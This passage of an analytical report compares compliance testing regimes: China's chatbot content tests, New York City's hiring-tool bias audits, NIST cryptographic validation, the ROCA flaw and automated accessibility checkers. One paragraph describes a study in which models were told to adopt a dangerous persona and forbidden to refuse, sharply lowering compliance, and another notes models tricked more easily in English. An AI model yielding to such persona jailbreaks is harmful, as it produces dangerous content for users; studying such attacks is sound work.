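Officials don't publish their own test questions. In July 2024 Euronews, citing the Financial Times, reported that officials would test models on political topics and on President Xi Jinping. One company said its model failed the first round for unclear reasons and passed after the company guessed at what to change. The lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise similarly described repeated rounds of testing and adjustment, with content as the main concern. Some said the regulator had outsourced the tests. Companies can always try again, so no model fails permanently, but some may spend a long time in the process.

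The regulator has also reportedly asked for far more than the written minimum of 2,000 test questions. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) cites a Wall Street Journal report that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer. About half of the questions to be declined concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

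Secret official tests make the evidence stronger, because a company can't prepare its model for the exact questions. They also make the public pass mark less useful to companies. A start-up can score 95 per cent on its own questions, meet every published numerical requirement, and still have its application returned without knowing why.

### Training a model on its own test

The standard's section on model training suggests that companies build a bank of questions that make the model produce risky output, use the bank to "optimize the model", and then test it again. This is a good way to remove faults, but the standard doesn't tell companies to keep these questions separate from the ones they use for the assessment. If the two sets overlap, a pass may show only that the model has learned the answers. Appendix B's advice to update the test questions every month reduces this risk if the new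 questions differ enough from the old ones.

Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, which are subject to the rules, helped draft the 2025 standard alongside universities and state institutes.

Independent tests give some idea of how demanding the questions are. In *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026) put 2,303 questions in Chinese to 20 models. They wrote 203 questions on China's constitution and took the other 2,100 from a public set by Fudan University and a state standards institute, both of which helped draft the standard. Five of the eleven non-Chinese models met the compliance threshold. Claude 4.5 gave acceptable answers to 98.3 per cent of the questions and GPT-5.1 to 95.7 per cent, compared with 98.0 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3. Some models did well largely by refusing to answer, so the separate limit on refusals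 matters.

When the researchers told the models to adopt a dangerous persona and forbade them to refuse, the average for Chinese models fell from 97.0 to 90.6 per cent, and for the others from 88.6 to 61.4 per cent. A company can therefore get a much better result by writing only plain questions.

Automated marking is another weak point. Cui and colleagues compared their software with the majority verdict of three legal experts on 249 questions. A single language model agreed with the experts 94.4 per cent of the time but, judging by the reported figures, missed 9 of the 22 violations. Three models voting together, after learning from expert feedback, missed only one. The human check in the standard is therefore worthwhile, but two companies could still mark the same answer differently, since even the experts agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.61).

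An institute under China's industry ministry is now building a common benchmark. In a July 2026 notice, it described current frameworks as inadequate and said it plans to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the standard (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). Shared questions would stop companies from setting themselves an easy test. But the institute is recruiting companies to help build the benchmark, so it will need to keep some questions secret from them.

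### Political content and safety in one score

The Chinese rules regulate a chatbot's answers, so a sample of answers is more direct evidence of conformity than most of the tests matched to the EU's AI Act. Anyone outside the Chinese system will have difficulty with what counts as a bad answer. The first group of risks includes both promoting terrorism and violence and harming the national image or inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. An accurate account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre could count as a failure, in the same total as an answer that promotes terrorism. A score of 95 per cent is therefore a poor measure of safety in the usual sense, though it may be good evidence of conformity with Chinese rules.

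The rules may still make chatbots safer in other ways. *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025) cites researchers outside China who say that Chinese chatbots often produce less violence and pornography and are less likely to steer people towards self-harm. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, adds that they can be easier than American ones to trick into giving dangerous information when the user writes in English. American researchers also found that much of the censorship vanished when they ran Chinese models on their own computers, which suggests that filters do much of the censoring. This makes the regulator's access to unfiltered accounts important.

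The test has no category for the most severe dangers. TC260-003 directed companies to watch for AI that can deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and for its use in writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons, but listed none of these among the 31 risks. The 2025 standard omits the passage. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that China's existing requirements for assessment before release and continuous monitoring could be extended to such threats. For now, a model that helped a user design a pathogen would lose marks only if the company had written a question about it and the marker classed the answer under one of the listed risks, such as endangering national security.

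## New York City's bias audit law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that relies on software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor calculate every year how often the software favours each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and must publish the results. Unlike the Chinese standard for chatbots, the law sets no pass mark, so the employer can keep using the software whatever the results are.

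The City Council passed the law in 2021. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and has enforced them since 5 July 2023. Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) says that no other jurisdiction had required bias audits of commercial algorithms before.

### What employers have to do

The law covers tools that score, rank or classify applicants, but only if the employer relies heavily on the output. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this as using the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or letting it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer decides for itself whether its use fits this definition. Suppose two hospitals use the invented nursing tool. One interviews whoever the tool ranks highest, so the law applies. The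 other says that its recruiters give the ranking no more weight than their own reading of the CV, so the law doesn't apply.

A covered employer may not use a tool whose last bias audit is more than a year old. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The auditor does not need the city's approval. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website with the results for each group, the source of the data and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown.

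The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and tell them which characteristics the tool assesses. The rule makes employers explain how to request another selection process, but they don't have to offer one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) therefore overstates the rule when it describes a right to "opt out". Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

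The rule requires a set of rates and ratios but leaves the rest of the audit's method open. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Calculating the impact ratio

The central statistic is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

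If a tool passes 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.60 and 0.42. The impact ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70 for women and 1.00 for men.

For tools that score people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, object that employers set their own cut-offs, which may be far from the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The published audit would show a ratio of 0.92 for women. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and those are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

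A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and fourteen for combinations such as Asian women. It doesn't have to cover age, disability or pregnancy. It also wouldn't detect the nursing tool's bias against mothers returning to work. If the tool passes 250 of 500 men, 225 of 450 women with unbroken careers and 5 of 50 returning mothers, it passes 230 of 500 women in total. The ratio for women is then 0.92, even though the tool rejects nine out of ten returning mothers.

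Auditors may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. In DCWP's worked example, which has 2,571 applicants in the combined categories, the tool selects 7 of the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women. Their ratio, 0.789, is the only one in the example below 0.8. The auditor could omit it because these women are 0.7 per cent of the applicants, though the summary would still have to give their number and selection rate. There is a statistical case for the exclusion, because selecting one more of these women would have raised the ratio to 0.90. But the exclusion may also leave the smallest groups without a ratio year after year.

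### Audits based on other employers' applicants

Most employers lease their hiring tools, and vendors often arrange an audit that pools data from several customers. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's official FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), allows this but holds the employer responsible for making sure that an audit took place.

An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from several employers if it gave the auditor data from its own use of the tool, or if it has never used the tool. A first-time user can therefore publish ratios that include none of its own applicants. The other employers need not have filled similar jobs, so a hospital starting to screen nurses could rely on an audit of applicants for warehouse and bank teller jobs.

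An employer that has just started using a tool has no data of its own, so some use of other employers' data is unavoidable. This is harder to defend later, when the employer must contribute its data but the rule sets no minimum share. Suppose the nursing tool passes 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women at one hospital, a ratio of 0.40. If the vendor pools these people with 9,900 men and 9,900 women from other employers, where the tool passes half of each group, the ratio becomes 0.994, and the hospital can post that figure on its website. Gerchick and colleagues write that they often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit it had posted.

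If there is too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit, a term the city hasn't defined, the auditor can use test data instead. The city's only requirement for test data is that the summary explain where it came from. In one audit that Gerchick and colleagues read, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores tend to give every group about the same rate, whatever the tool would have done. In another audit, the test data produced identical selection rates for all groups.

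The required arithmetic is simple enough for software to do. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe a program that their audit firm, Eticas.ai, built to help employers comply. They say the parts of the law that need attention include the data requirements, the choice of demographic groups and the impact ratio.

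### What discrimination law asks

DCWP's second worked example is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In its results table, Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33 and white men 0.47. An employer that published this table would have met the audit requirement, and Local Law 144 would not stop it from using the tool. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and DCWP passes discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

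US employment law does have a rough threshold for the same ratio, the four-fifths rule, under which federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, calls it "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio of 0.70 therefore doesn't settle whether an employer broke the law. The employer can respond that its selection method is job-related and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by showing that another method would have served the employer equally well with less harm to the group, and that the employer refused to adopt it.

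The ratio doesn't help with either of these later steps. If the nursing tool passes 42 per cent of one group because the rest have no nursing licence, 0.70 is probably lawful. A tool that rewards unbroken employment might have a ratio of 0.85 and still be unlawful, if checking for recent training would identify good nurses equally well. And a tool that picked applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1.00 and tell the hospital nothing about who can do the job. (Some of the bias benchmarks in COMPL-AI have the same weakness.)

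Disability claims often need no statistics. An applicant with a hand tremor who fails a timed typing game may have a claim simply because the employer refused to offer an alternative. The required audit omits age as well as disability, although the first hiring algorithm case that the EEOC settled, in 2023, concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants.

### Whether a metric can decide what is fair

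*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) argues more broadly that European judges assess indirect discrimination case by case. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. Judges decide which people to compare, how large and how serious the disadvantage must be, and which evidence to admit, and the EU's Court of Justice has not set a consistent threshold for any of these decisions. A programmer who chooses a metric and a cut-off has to settle these points in advance, for every case, without hearing from anyone involved.

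The choice of people to compare can change the answer completely. The 60 men and 42 women from the first example might have applied for two kinds of post:

| Post | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ward | 45 of 50 | 18 of 20 | 1.00 |
| Specialist unit | 15 of 50 | 24 of 80 | 1.00 |
| Both together | 60 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.70 |

Women did as well as men in each competition, but more of them entered the harder one. If they preferred specialist work, 1.00 is the fairer description. If the hospital's advertising steered men towards the ward posts, a court might think 0.70 more relevant. The selection data would be the same in both cases, so someone has to find out what the hospital did.

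The usual defense of the law is that without it, applicants, journalists and researchers would know even less about how these tools treat people, and employers could avoid finding out. Wright and colleagues are critical of the law but think its most likely benefit is that it makes employers measure what their tools do, discuss the results and consider whether they need the tools. One company told them it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs but still used them elsewhere. It is unknown whether this helped applicants, because nobody has to publish impact ratios for human recruiters.

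The two positions are closer than they look, because Wachter and colleagues also want a standard statistic. Theirs compares groups after sorting people by legitimate factors such as the type of post, and they offer it as evidence for judges rather than as a verdict. That use seems right, since a ratio of 0.40 gives a rejected applicant a reason to ask questions that would otherwise be hard to justify. But it helps only if employers publish their ratios and readers can trust the figures.

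### What employers have published

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers and searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then verified the results and wrote to the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. In total, they found 18 audit reports (5 per cent of employers) and 13 notices (3 per cent). Only 11 employers had published both.

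These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. Of the 391 employers, 124 had no job open in New York at the time, and others may not have used a covered tool or may have sent their notices by email. Of the 26 firms that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. The sample also leans towards professional jobs, since most of the employers hire Cornell graduates.

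Of the 386 published impact ratios, only nine (2 per cent) were below 0.8, though the paper elsewhere says 96 per cent were above it, which doesn't quite match. Employers may have withheld bad results. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Withholding an audit can be rational, because a ratio of 0.6 on a company's website is useful to anyone suing it, while fines under Local Law 144 come to at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. The threat from federal agencies has weakened since April 2025, when an executive order told them to deprioritise disparate-impact cases, but applicants can still sue.

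Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 from 44 reports. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This figure is higher than the earlier 2 per cent partly because it counts audits rather than ratios, and a full audit has 23 ratios. If 2.3 per cent of ratios fell below 0.8 at random, about 42 per cent of full audits would contain at least one such ratio.

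Missing data is a more serious problem. Applicants may decline to give their sex or race, the city doesn't let auditors infer it, and 83 per cent of the audits lacked it for some people. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rate that a group could have:

selected / (applied + unknown) ≤ rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (applied + unknown)

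Suppose 40 people of unknown sex applied along with the 100 men and 100 women. If all 40 were women whom the tool rejected, the rate for women would be 42/140, or 30 per cent, and their ratio would be 0.50. If all 40 were women whom it selected, the ratio would be 0.98. Under bounds calculated this way, 70 per cent of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. The researchers concede that the people with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. If those people instead resemble the known applicants, the figure is 28 per cent.

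Auditors don't all calculate the ratio in the same way. The rule requires comparison with the most-selected group, so a correctly calculated ratio can't exceed 1. But 54 per cent of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, usually because the auditor had used a different group for comparison.

Companies have nonetheless presented the audits as showing that tools have no problem with bias. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", even where data on sex or race were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had reported a failure. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the law gives no basis for either this claim or the auditor's.

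### The Comptroller's audit and what followed

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review calling DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 ineffective. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and phoned 311, the city's helpline, posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 75 per cent of the test calls never reached DCWP. The operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

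DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of auditors, the data and the way employers posted the results. Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified all 32 companies as publishing audits, so the checks provided little information about employers that had published nothing.

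DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources were the reason it worked mainly from complaints. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that it accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits every year and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. The refusal to look beyond complaints is the most damaging, because an applicant who never learns that software rejected them has nothing to complain about. (Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, performs these audits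 and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given him more money and staff. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. A November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The city does not appear to have announced a penalty under Local Law 144 since the Comptroller's report. DLA Piper advises employers not to assume that an audit supplied by a vendor complies with the law.

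## Automated tests in cryptography and web accessibility

Makers of encryption products and websites have relied on automated tests for much longer than AI companies have. In cryptography, these tests give strong evidence that a product calculates correctly. In web accessibility, they find some faults quickly and cheaply, but most tools miss more than half of all faults, and under EU monitoring rules a test that finds no faults doesn't establish compliance.

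### How NIST tests encryption

The US standards agency NIST and the Canadian government have validated software and hardware implementations of cryptographic algorithms since 1995. A server now does the testing, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program*. *Automated Cryptographic Validation Protocol (ACVP)* (Celi, 2021) describes the steps. The tester first tells the server what the product can do, such as which message lengths it accepts. The server then generates suitable inputs, the product processes them and returns its outputs, and the server compares these with the correct answers.

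This works because the specification is exact. SHA-256, for example, is a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint. Its standard fixes every step of the calculation, so all correct implementations produce the same 256 bits for the same message. A faulty implementation that produced random bits would have a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of getting a given answer right. Any wrong output proves that the implementation is faulty, and nobody has to interpret the result. With the nursing tool, an apparent error may only mean that the recruiter who labelled the application was wrong.

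Passing the tests does not prove that a product is correct. If a fault affected one input in a million, the product would still pass 10,000 random tests 99 per cent of the time. NIST reduces this risk by choosing some inputs that are likely to expose mistakes. NIST also never receives the product, so it relies on the tester to run the inputs through that product rather than other software known to be correct. For this reason, only accredited laboratories can use the server that leads to a certificate, though anyone can practise on a free demonstration server.

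The result also covers only the algorithm, while customers buy a cryptographic module, such as a chip or software library that stores keys and runs several algorithms. A module could encrypt correctly but leave the key in an unprotected file. US federal agencies need modules that meet a standard called FIPS 140. A module's algorithms must be validated before the module can be, but NIST warns that a product doesn't meet FIPS 140 just because all its algorithms have passed. The current version also covers how the module identifies its operators, stores and erases keys, resists tampering and tests itself, and how the vendor develops and maintains it.

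NIST's *ACVP Protocol* (2024) states that the protocol does not define conformance criteria such as those in FIPS 140. A laboratory reports that a product passed the tests for a named algorithm. Promptfoo, by contrast, reports its results under the names of articles of the AI Act.

### The ROCA flaw

In October 2017, five researchers announced that a software library from the chipmaker Infineon had been generating weak keys for RSA, a widely used encryption and signature method. To make an RSA key, a device picks two large secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product, N. The key is safe only if nobody can work out p and q from N. Infineon's library picked only primes of this form:

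p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

M is the fixed product of many small primes (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 and so on), and "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. Only k and a change from one prime to the next. Very few primes have this form, so an attacker has far fewer possibilities to search.

*Reconstructing ROCA* (Bernstein and Lange, 2017) quotes the researchers' estimates of how long an attack would take on a single processor core. A 1024-bit key would take less than three months, and a 2048-bit key less than 100 years. An attacker can divide the work, so 1,000 rented cores would reduce 100 years to about five weeks.

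According to CRoCS's *ROCA*, the discoverers' account, the flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified under FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) repeated this warning to EU institutions. Estonia used the chips in its national identity cards. According to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017), it blocked the affected cards on 3 November 2017 and began to replace their certificates, though officials had found no sign of identity theft.

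The certified devices passed because the weak keys worked. A tester can check that a finished key's p and q are prime and have the right length, and that the key decrypts what it encrypted. Infineon's keys met these conditions. But key generation has no single correct output, since the device should produce a different key each time. The key must also be unpredictable, and a tester can't establish that by checking keys one at a time.

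Human evaluators missed the flaw too, so ROCA is not simply a case of a machine overlooking something an expert would have seen. The chip and its firmware had a Common Criteria certificate at level EAL 5+, on a scale that goes up to 7. *ROCA* (2017), a comment by the security company RSA, calls this a pretty extensive certification and describes the flaw as subtle and only recently discovered.

Once the researchers knew the pattern, an automated test for it was easy to write. One of the factors of M is 11, and the powers of 65537 always leave a remainder of 1 or 10 when divided by 11, so every affected N does too. For sound keys, the remainders 1 to 10 are about equally likely, so the chance that ten sound keys all fit the pattern is about 1 in 10 million. The researchers released tools that let anyone check a key from its public part alone. For this flaw, an automated test became better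 evidence than an expert's opinion, but only after someone had thought of what to test for. Similarly, someone has to think of career breaks before a benchmark can reveal that the nursing tool rejects returning mothers.

### Accessibility rules and automated checkers

An accessible website is one that disabled people can use, for example with a keyboard instead of a mouse or with a screen reader, which reads the page aloud. Laws in many countries rely on the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), written by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Their "success criteria" have three levels, A, AA and AAA, and most laws require the first two. Version 2.1 has 50 criteria at those levels (Mishra, Karthik and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing*). A website conforms only if it meets every criterion that applies to it, so an average score would have no meaning here either.

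In the EU, the harmonised standard EN 301 549 sets accessibility requirements for digital products and services. Its 2021 version adopts WCAG 2.1's A and AA criteria for web pages. A public body that follows this version is presumed to comply with Directive 2016/2102, the EU law on the accessibility of public sector websites and apps.

Some of the criteria suit software very well. One concerns the contrast between text and background:

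contrast ratio = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

L₁ is the brightness of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Black on white has a ratio of 1.05 / 0.05 = 21, and ordinary text needs at least 4.5. Grey text on white with a ratio of 4.48 fails, while a slightly darker grey with 4.54 passes. Any two tools that read the colours correctly will agree on these results.

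Automated tests can only partly check other criteria. For example, an image needs a text alternative that a screen reader can read out. A conventional checker can detect whether there is any text, but not whether it describes the picture.

### Planting faults to test the checkers

In a message in the WebAIM mailing list archive, a team at the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) explains that some government departments had been relying too much on automated accessibility checkers and skipping manual testing. The team built a web page with 143 deliberate accessibility failures in 19 categories, ran ten checkers on it and counted the failures each one found, as described in *What we found when we tested tools on the world’s least-accessible webpage* (2017).

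The best tool found 37 per cent of the barriers and the worst 17 per cent. All ten missed the same 42 barriers, or 29 per cent, including links distinguished from other text only by colour. A later version of the experiment, *How do automated accessibility checkers compare?* (2018), tested 13 tools on 142 barriers, and the best found 40 per cent. Some tools also flag places for a person to inspect, and counting those prompts raised the highest figure to 50 per cent.

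These percentages depend on which failures the team planted. One commenter, Steve Green, noted that the page had no date pickers, carousels or custom form controls, which cause many serious failures on real websites and which tools handle badly. Another, Wilco Fiers, objected that nobody builds pages like this one, and that tools designed to avoid false alarms will report less. Both objections are fair, but the team knew exactly what there was to find, an advantage that most evaluations of testing tools lack.

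Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment for the AI compliance suites, though it would be fairly simple to do. A researcher could build one version of the nursing tool that rejects returning mothers, another that ignores a recruiter's corrections and a third that stops keeping logs, and count how many of these faults Promptfoo's AI Act preset detects.

### Newer measurements

Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared the open-source checker axe-core with accessibility experts' reports on 24 pages of scholarly websites. The experts had found 78 cases in which a page failed a particular criterion, and axe-core found 28 of them. *InterA11y* (Zhong, Mallavarapu and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on ten criteria for which a tester often has to operate the page. Even the combination of rules from eleven checkers that worked best on its test cases found only a third of the failures.

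| Source | Failures counted | Found by rule-based checkers |
|---|---|---|
| GDS, 2017 | 143 planted in one page | 17% to 37%, depending on the tool |
| GDS, 2018 | 142 planted in one page | 13% to 40%, depending on the tool |
| Mishra and colleagues | 78 from expert reports | 36% (axe-core) |
| Zhong and colleagues | 316 in small test cases, many needing interaction | 33.5% (best combination of rules) |

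Deque, the company behind axe, gives a higher figure of 57 per cent. It counts individual issues, so a page with 200 unlabelled images contributes 200 issues that a checker can find easily. The usual estimate is 20 to 30 per cent when coverage is counted by criteria. A study by Fischer and others, which Zhong and colleagues cite, found that widely used checkers together covered only a sixth of the criteria. All these figures may be accurate, but as with the question counts in Bench-2-CoP, readers need to know what each percentage is a share of.

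Despite their low detection rate, checkers are the only practical way to monitor millions of websites. HTTP Archive runs axe-core's checks on some 17 million every month. Most of what axe-core reports is also correct. On the scholarly pages, it raised only 3 alarms that the experts' reports didn't support. Other tools are less accurate. In Zhong and colleagues' difficult cases, on average 36 per cent of the checkers' reports were wrong, so somebody should check a reported failure before acting on it.

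Language models have changed these results a good deal. Mishra and colleagues gave a model tools for operating a web page and separate instructions for each criterion. The agents found 67 of the 78 failures, including nine of the ten keyboard problems, all of which axe-core had missed. They also reported 53 problems that the experts hadn't listed. Some of these may be real, because the researchers assumed that a page met any criterion the experts' report didn't mention. When the team ran one model twice, 9 of its 250 verdicts changed.

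Zhong and colleagues' agent did better on false alarms. On 197 expert-labelled elements from real pages, it found 79 per cent of the failures, and 93 per cent of its reports were correct. But it covers only ten criteria, and it found only about half of the problems with keyboard use and with cues and feedback such as error messages. It costs about a cent per check, so a developer can run it often, but a company that uses it to show compliance would still miss about a fifth of the failures.

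### How the EU monitors public websites

EU monitoring rules reflect this difference between finding faults and proving their absence. Every member state must check a sample of public sector websites each year. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/1524* (2018) defines two methods for these checks, an in-depth one "to verify compliance" and a simplified one "to detect non-compliance".

| | Simplified monitoring | In-depth monitoring |
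|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A subset | All of them |
| Main method | Automated tests as far as reasonably possible | Thorough review of pages and complete processes, possibly with disabled users |
| Pages | The home page and a suitable number of others | Home, login, help and contact pages, at least one page per service, and a random sample |
| Minimum number of websites for a country of 10 million people | 375 | 24 |

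In-depth monitors have to go through each sampled process, such as applying for a parking permit, from start to finish and examine the forms, error messages and confirmations. This takes far longer than a scan, so the sample is small. The arrangement seems sensible, since the scans cover many sites and the reviews find problems that scans miss. But most of the websites a country monitors get only the scan, and a site with no detected errors may still be unusable for some visitors.

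Member states must also publish a table showing how their tests relate to the requirements. The table maps clauses to tests, as COMPL-AI does, but under simplified monitoring, passing the tests doesn't establish that a site meets the corresponding requirements.

Under the rules for in-depth monitoring, a monitoring body may reuse a public body's own detailed evaluation only if it is less than three years old and meets the same conditions as an official one. The monitoring body must normally also consider the site's results from simplified monitoring, which is automated and cheaper, when deciding whether the evaluation report is valid. An authority could check the nursing tool's technical file the same way, by running a few hundred applications through the tool and comparing the results with the accuracy the provider declared.

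### The accessiBe case

The US company accessiBe Inc. and its Israeli parent sold accessWidget, an automated product that they said could make any website comply with WCAG. It changes how a page looks and behaves for a visitor without permanently changing the site's own code. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint*, the companies advertised that adding one line of code would immediately meet 30 per cent of WCAG's requirements. AI would then deal with the other 70 per cent within 48 hours and rescan the site every day to keep it compliant. It cost $490 a year for small websites.

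The FTC based its allegations on manual testing of accessiBe customers' websites. On one restaurant's site, the text alternative for a picture of meat was "Brown bread on white ceramic plate". A simple checker would accept this because the image has a text alternative. On other sites, keyboard users got stuck in a reservation form, and a screen reader announced a five-star rating as a "previous" button. The complaint adds that accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly all the sites they checked by hand. It cites the view of W3C and other experts that no automated tool alone can determine whether a website meets accessibility standards.

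According to the FTC, its commissioners voted 5–0 in January 2025 to accept a settlement with accessiBe and 3–0 that April to approve the final order. The FTC's *Decision and Order* required accessiBe to pay $1 million. For 20 years, the company may not claim that an automated product can make any website WCAG-compliant, or keep it compliant, unless it has competent and reliable evidence. This evidence must come from tests or studies that qualified people conducted objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate. The order also covers reviews that looked independent but that accessiBe had paid for.

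accessiBe admitted none of the allegations, and no court examined them. In accessiBe's *FTC Settlement Statement*, the company strongly disagrees and blames outdated information and "flawed testing methodologies", without saying what the flaws were. It also points out that the FTC didn't challenge its ability to make websites comply with the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). That is correct, and the ADA and WCAG are different things, but the FTC's case was about claims that named WCAG. In accessiBe's *Our response to the FTC settlement*, its founder says it settled so that it could concentrate on its products.

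Two commissioners, Ferguson and Holyoak, supported the case on narrower grounds, relying on the claims about customers' own websites. The complaint also mentioned barriers on outside websites that customers' pages linked to, such as a separate booking service, but the two commissioners took no position on whether a website's owner is responsible for those. AI compliance raises a similar question when a hiring tool sends applicants to another company's video interview software, which a scan of the hiring tool alone won't cover.

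The order binds only accessiBe, but under the same standard, Promptfoo would need evidence for its promise of "complete" AI Act testing. Its own tests could not provide that evidence.

### Which requirements have a checkable answer

Mishra and colleagues distinguish checks that depend on a rule, on meaning or on behaviour. Whether an image has a text alternative is a matter of rule. Whether the text conveys the image's purpose depends on meaning. Whether a keyboard user can leave a form depends on behaviour, so the tester has to operate the page. They stress that one criterion can involve several of these, and the same is true of the AI Act. Most of its requirements for high-risk systems have a part that a computer or a clerk can check and a part that somebody has to judge. For the nursing tool, they could divide like this:

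| Article | Checkable | Needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | The provider set its test limits before running the tests | The remaining risk is acceptable |
| 10, data | The training data include 400 people with career breaks | The data represent future applicants well enough |
| 11, documentation | The file has all the required parts | An assessor can evaluate the tool from it |
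| 12, logging | The tool records every event on a given list | The list is sufficient to trace a problem |
| 13, transparency | The instructions state the accuracy and the metric | A recruiter can understand and use them |
| 14, human oversight | The stop button works | A busy recruiter will notice a bad ranking and overrule it |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Recall is 0.96 on a fixed set of labelled applications | The labels are right and 0.96 is appropriate |

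Automated tests are good evidence for much of the middle column, and companies probably underuse them there. A script can trigger each event on the list and check whether it appears in the log. Such a test has close to a single right answer, as NIST's tests do, and is more reliable than a manager's assurance that logging works.

The right-hand column contains most of what the requirements are meant to achieve. A practical way to identify what belongs there is to see whether several competent people disagree about it when given the same material. They will agree on whether the stop button works, but may well disagree on whether the provider manages its risks properly, as the annotators of one AIReg-Bench excerpt did.

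Automated tests can check a few of the Act's provisions almost entirely. Providers must keep the logs that are under their control for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, the log must include the start and end time of each use. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as law enforcement. A program could search the records for any action with fewer than two names, but it couldn't detect whether the second person had looked at the images or just clicked "confirm".

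People with the authority to settle a judgement in advance can also move a question into the middle column. The contrast limit of 4.5 began as a judgement about how much loss of eyesight a website should allow for. Once W3C had fixed the number, any developer could check a page against it in a second. The sector profiles that Bisconti and Galisai propose could similarly set a threshold for a hiring tool's recall.

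## Certification failures: breast implants, diesel cars and SOC 2 reports

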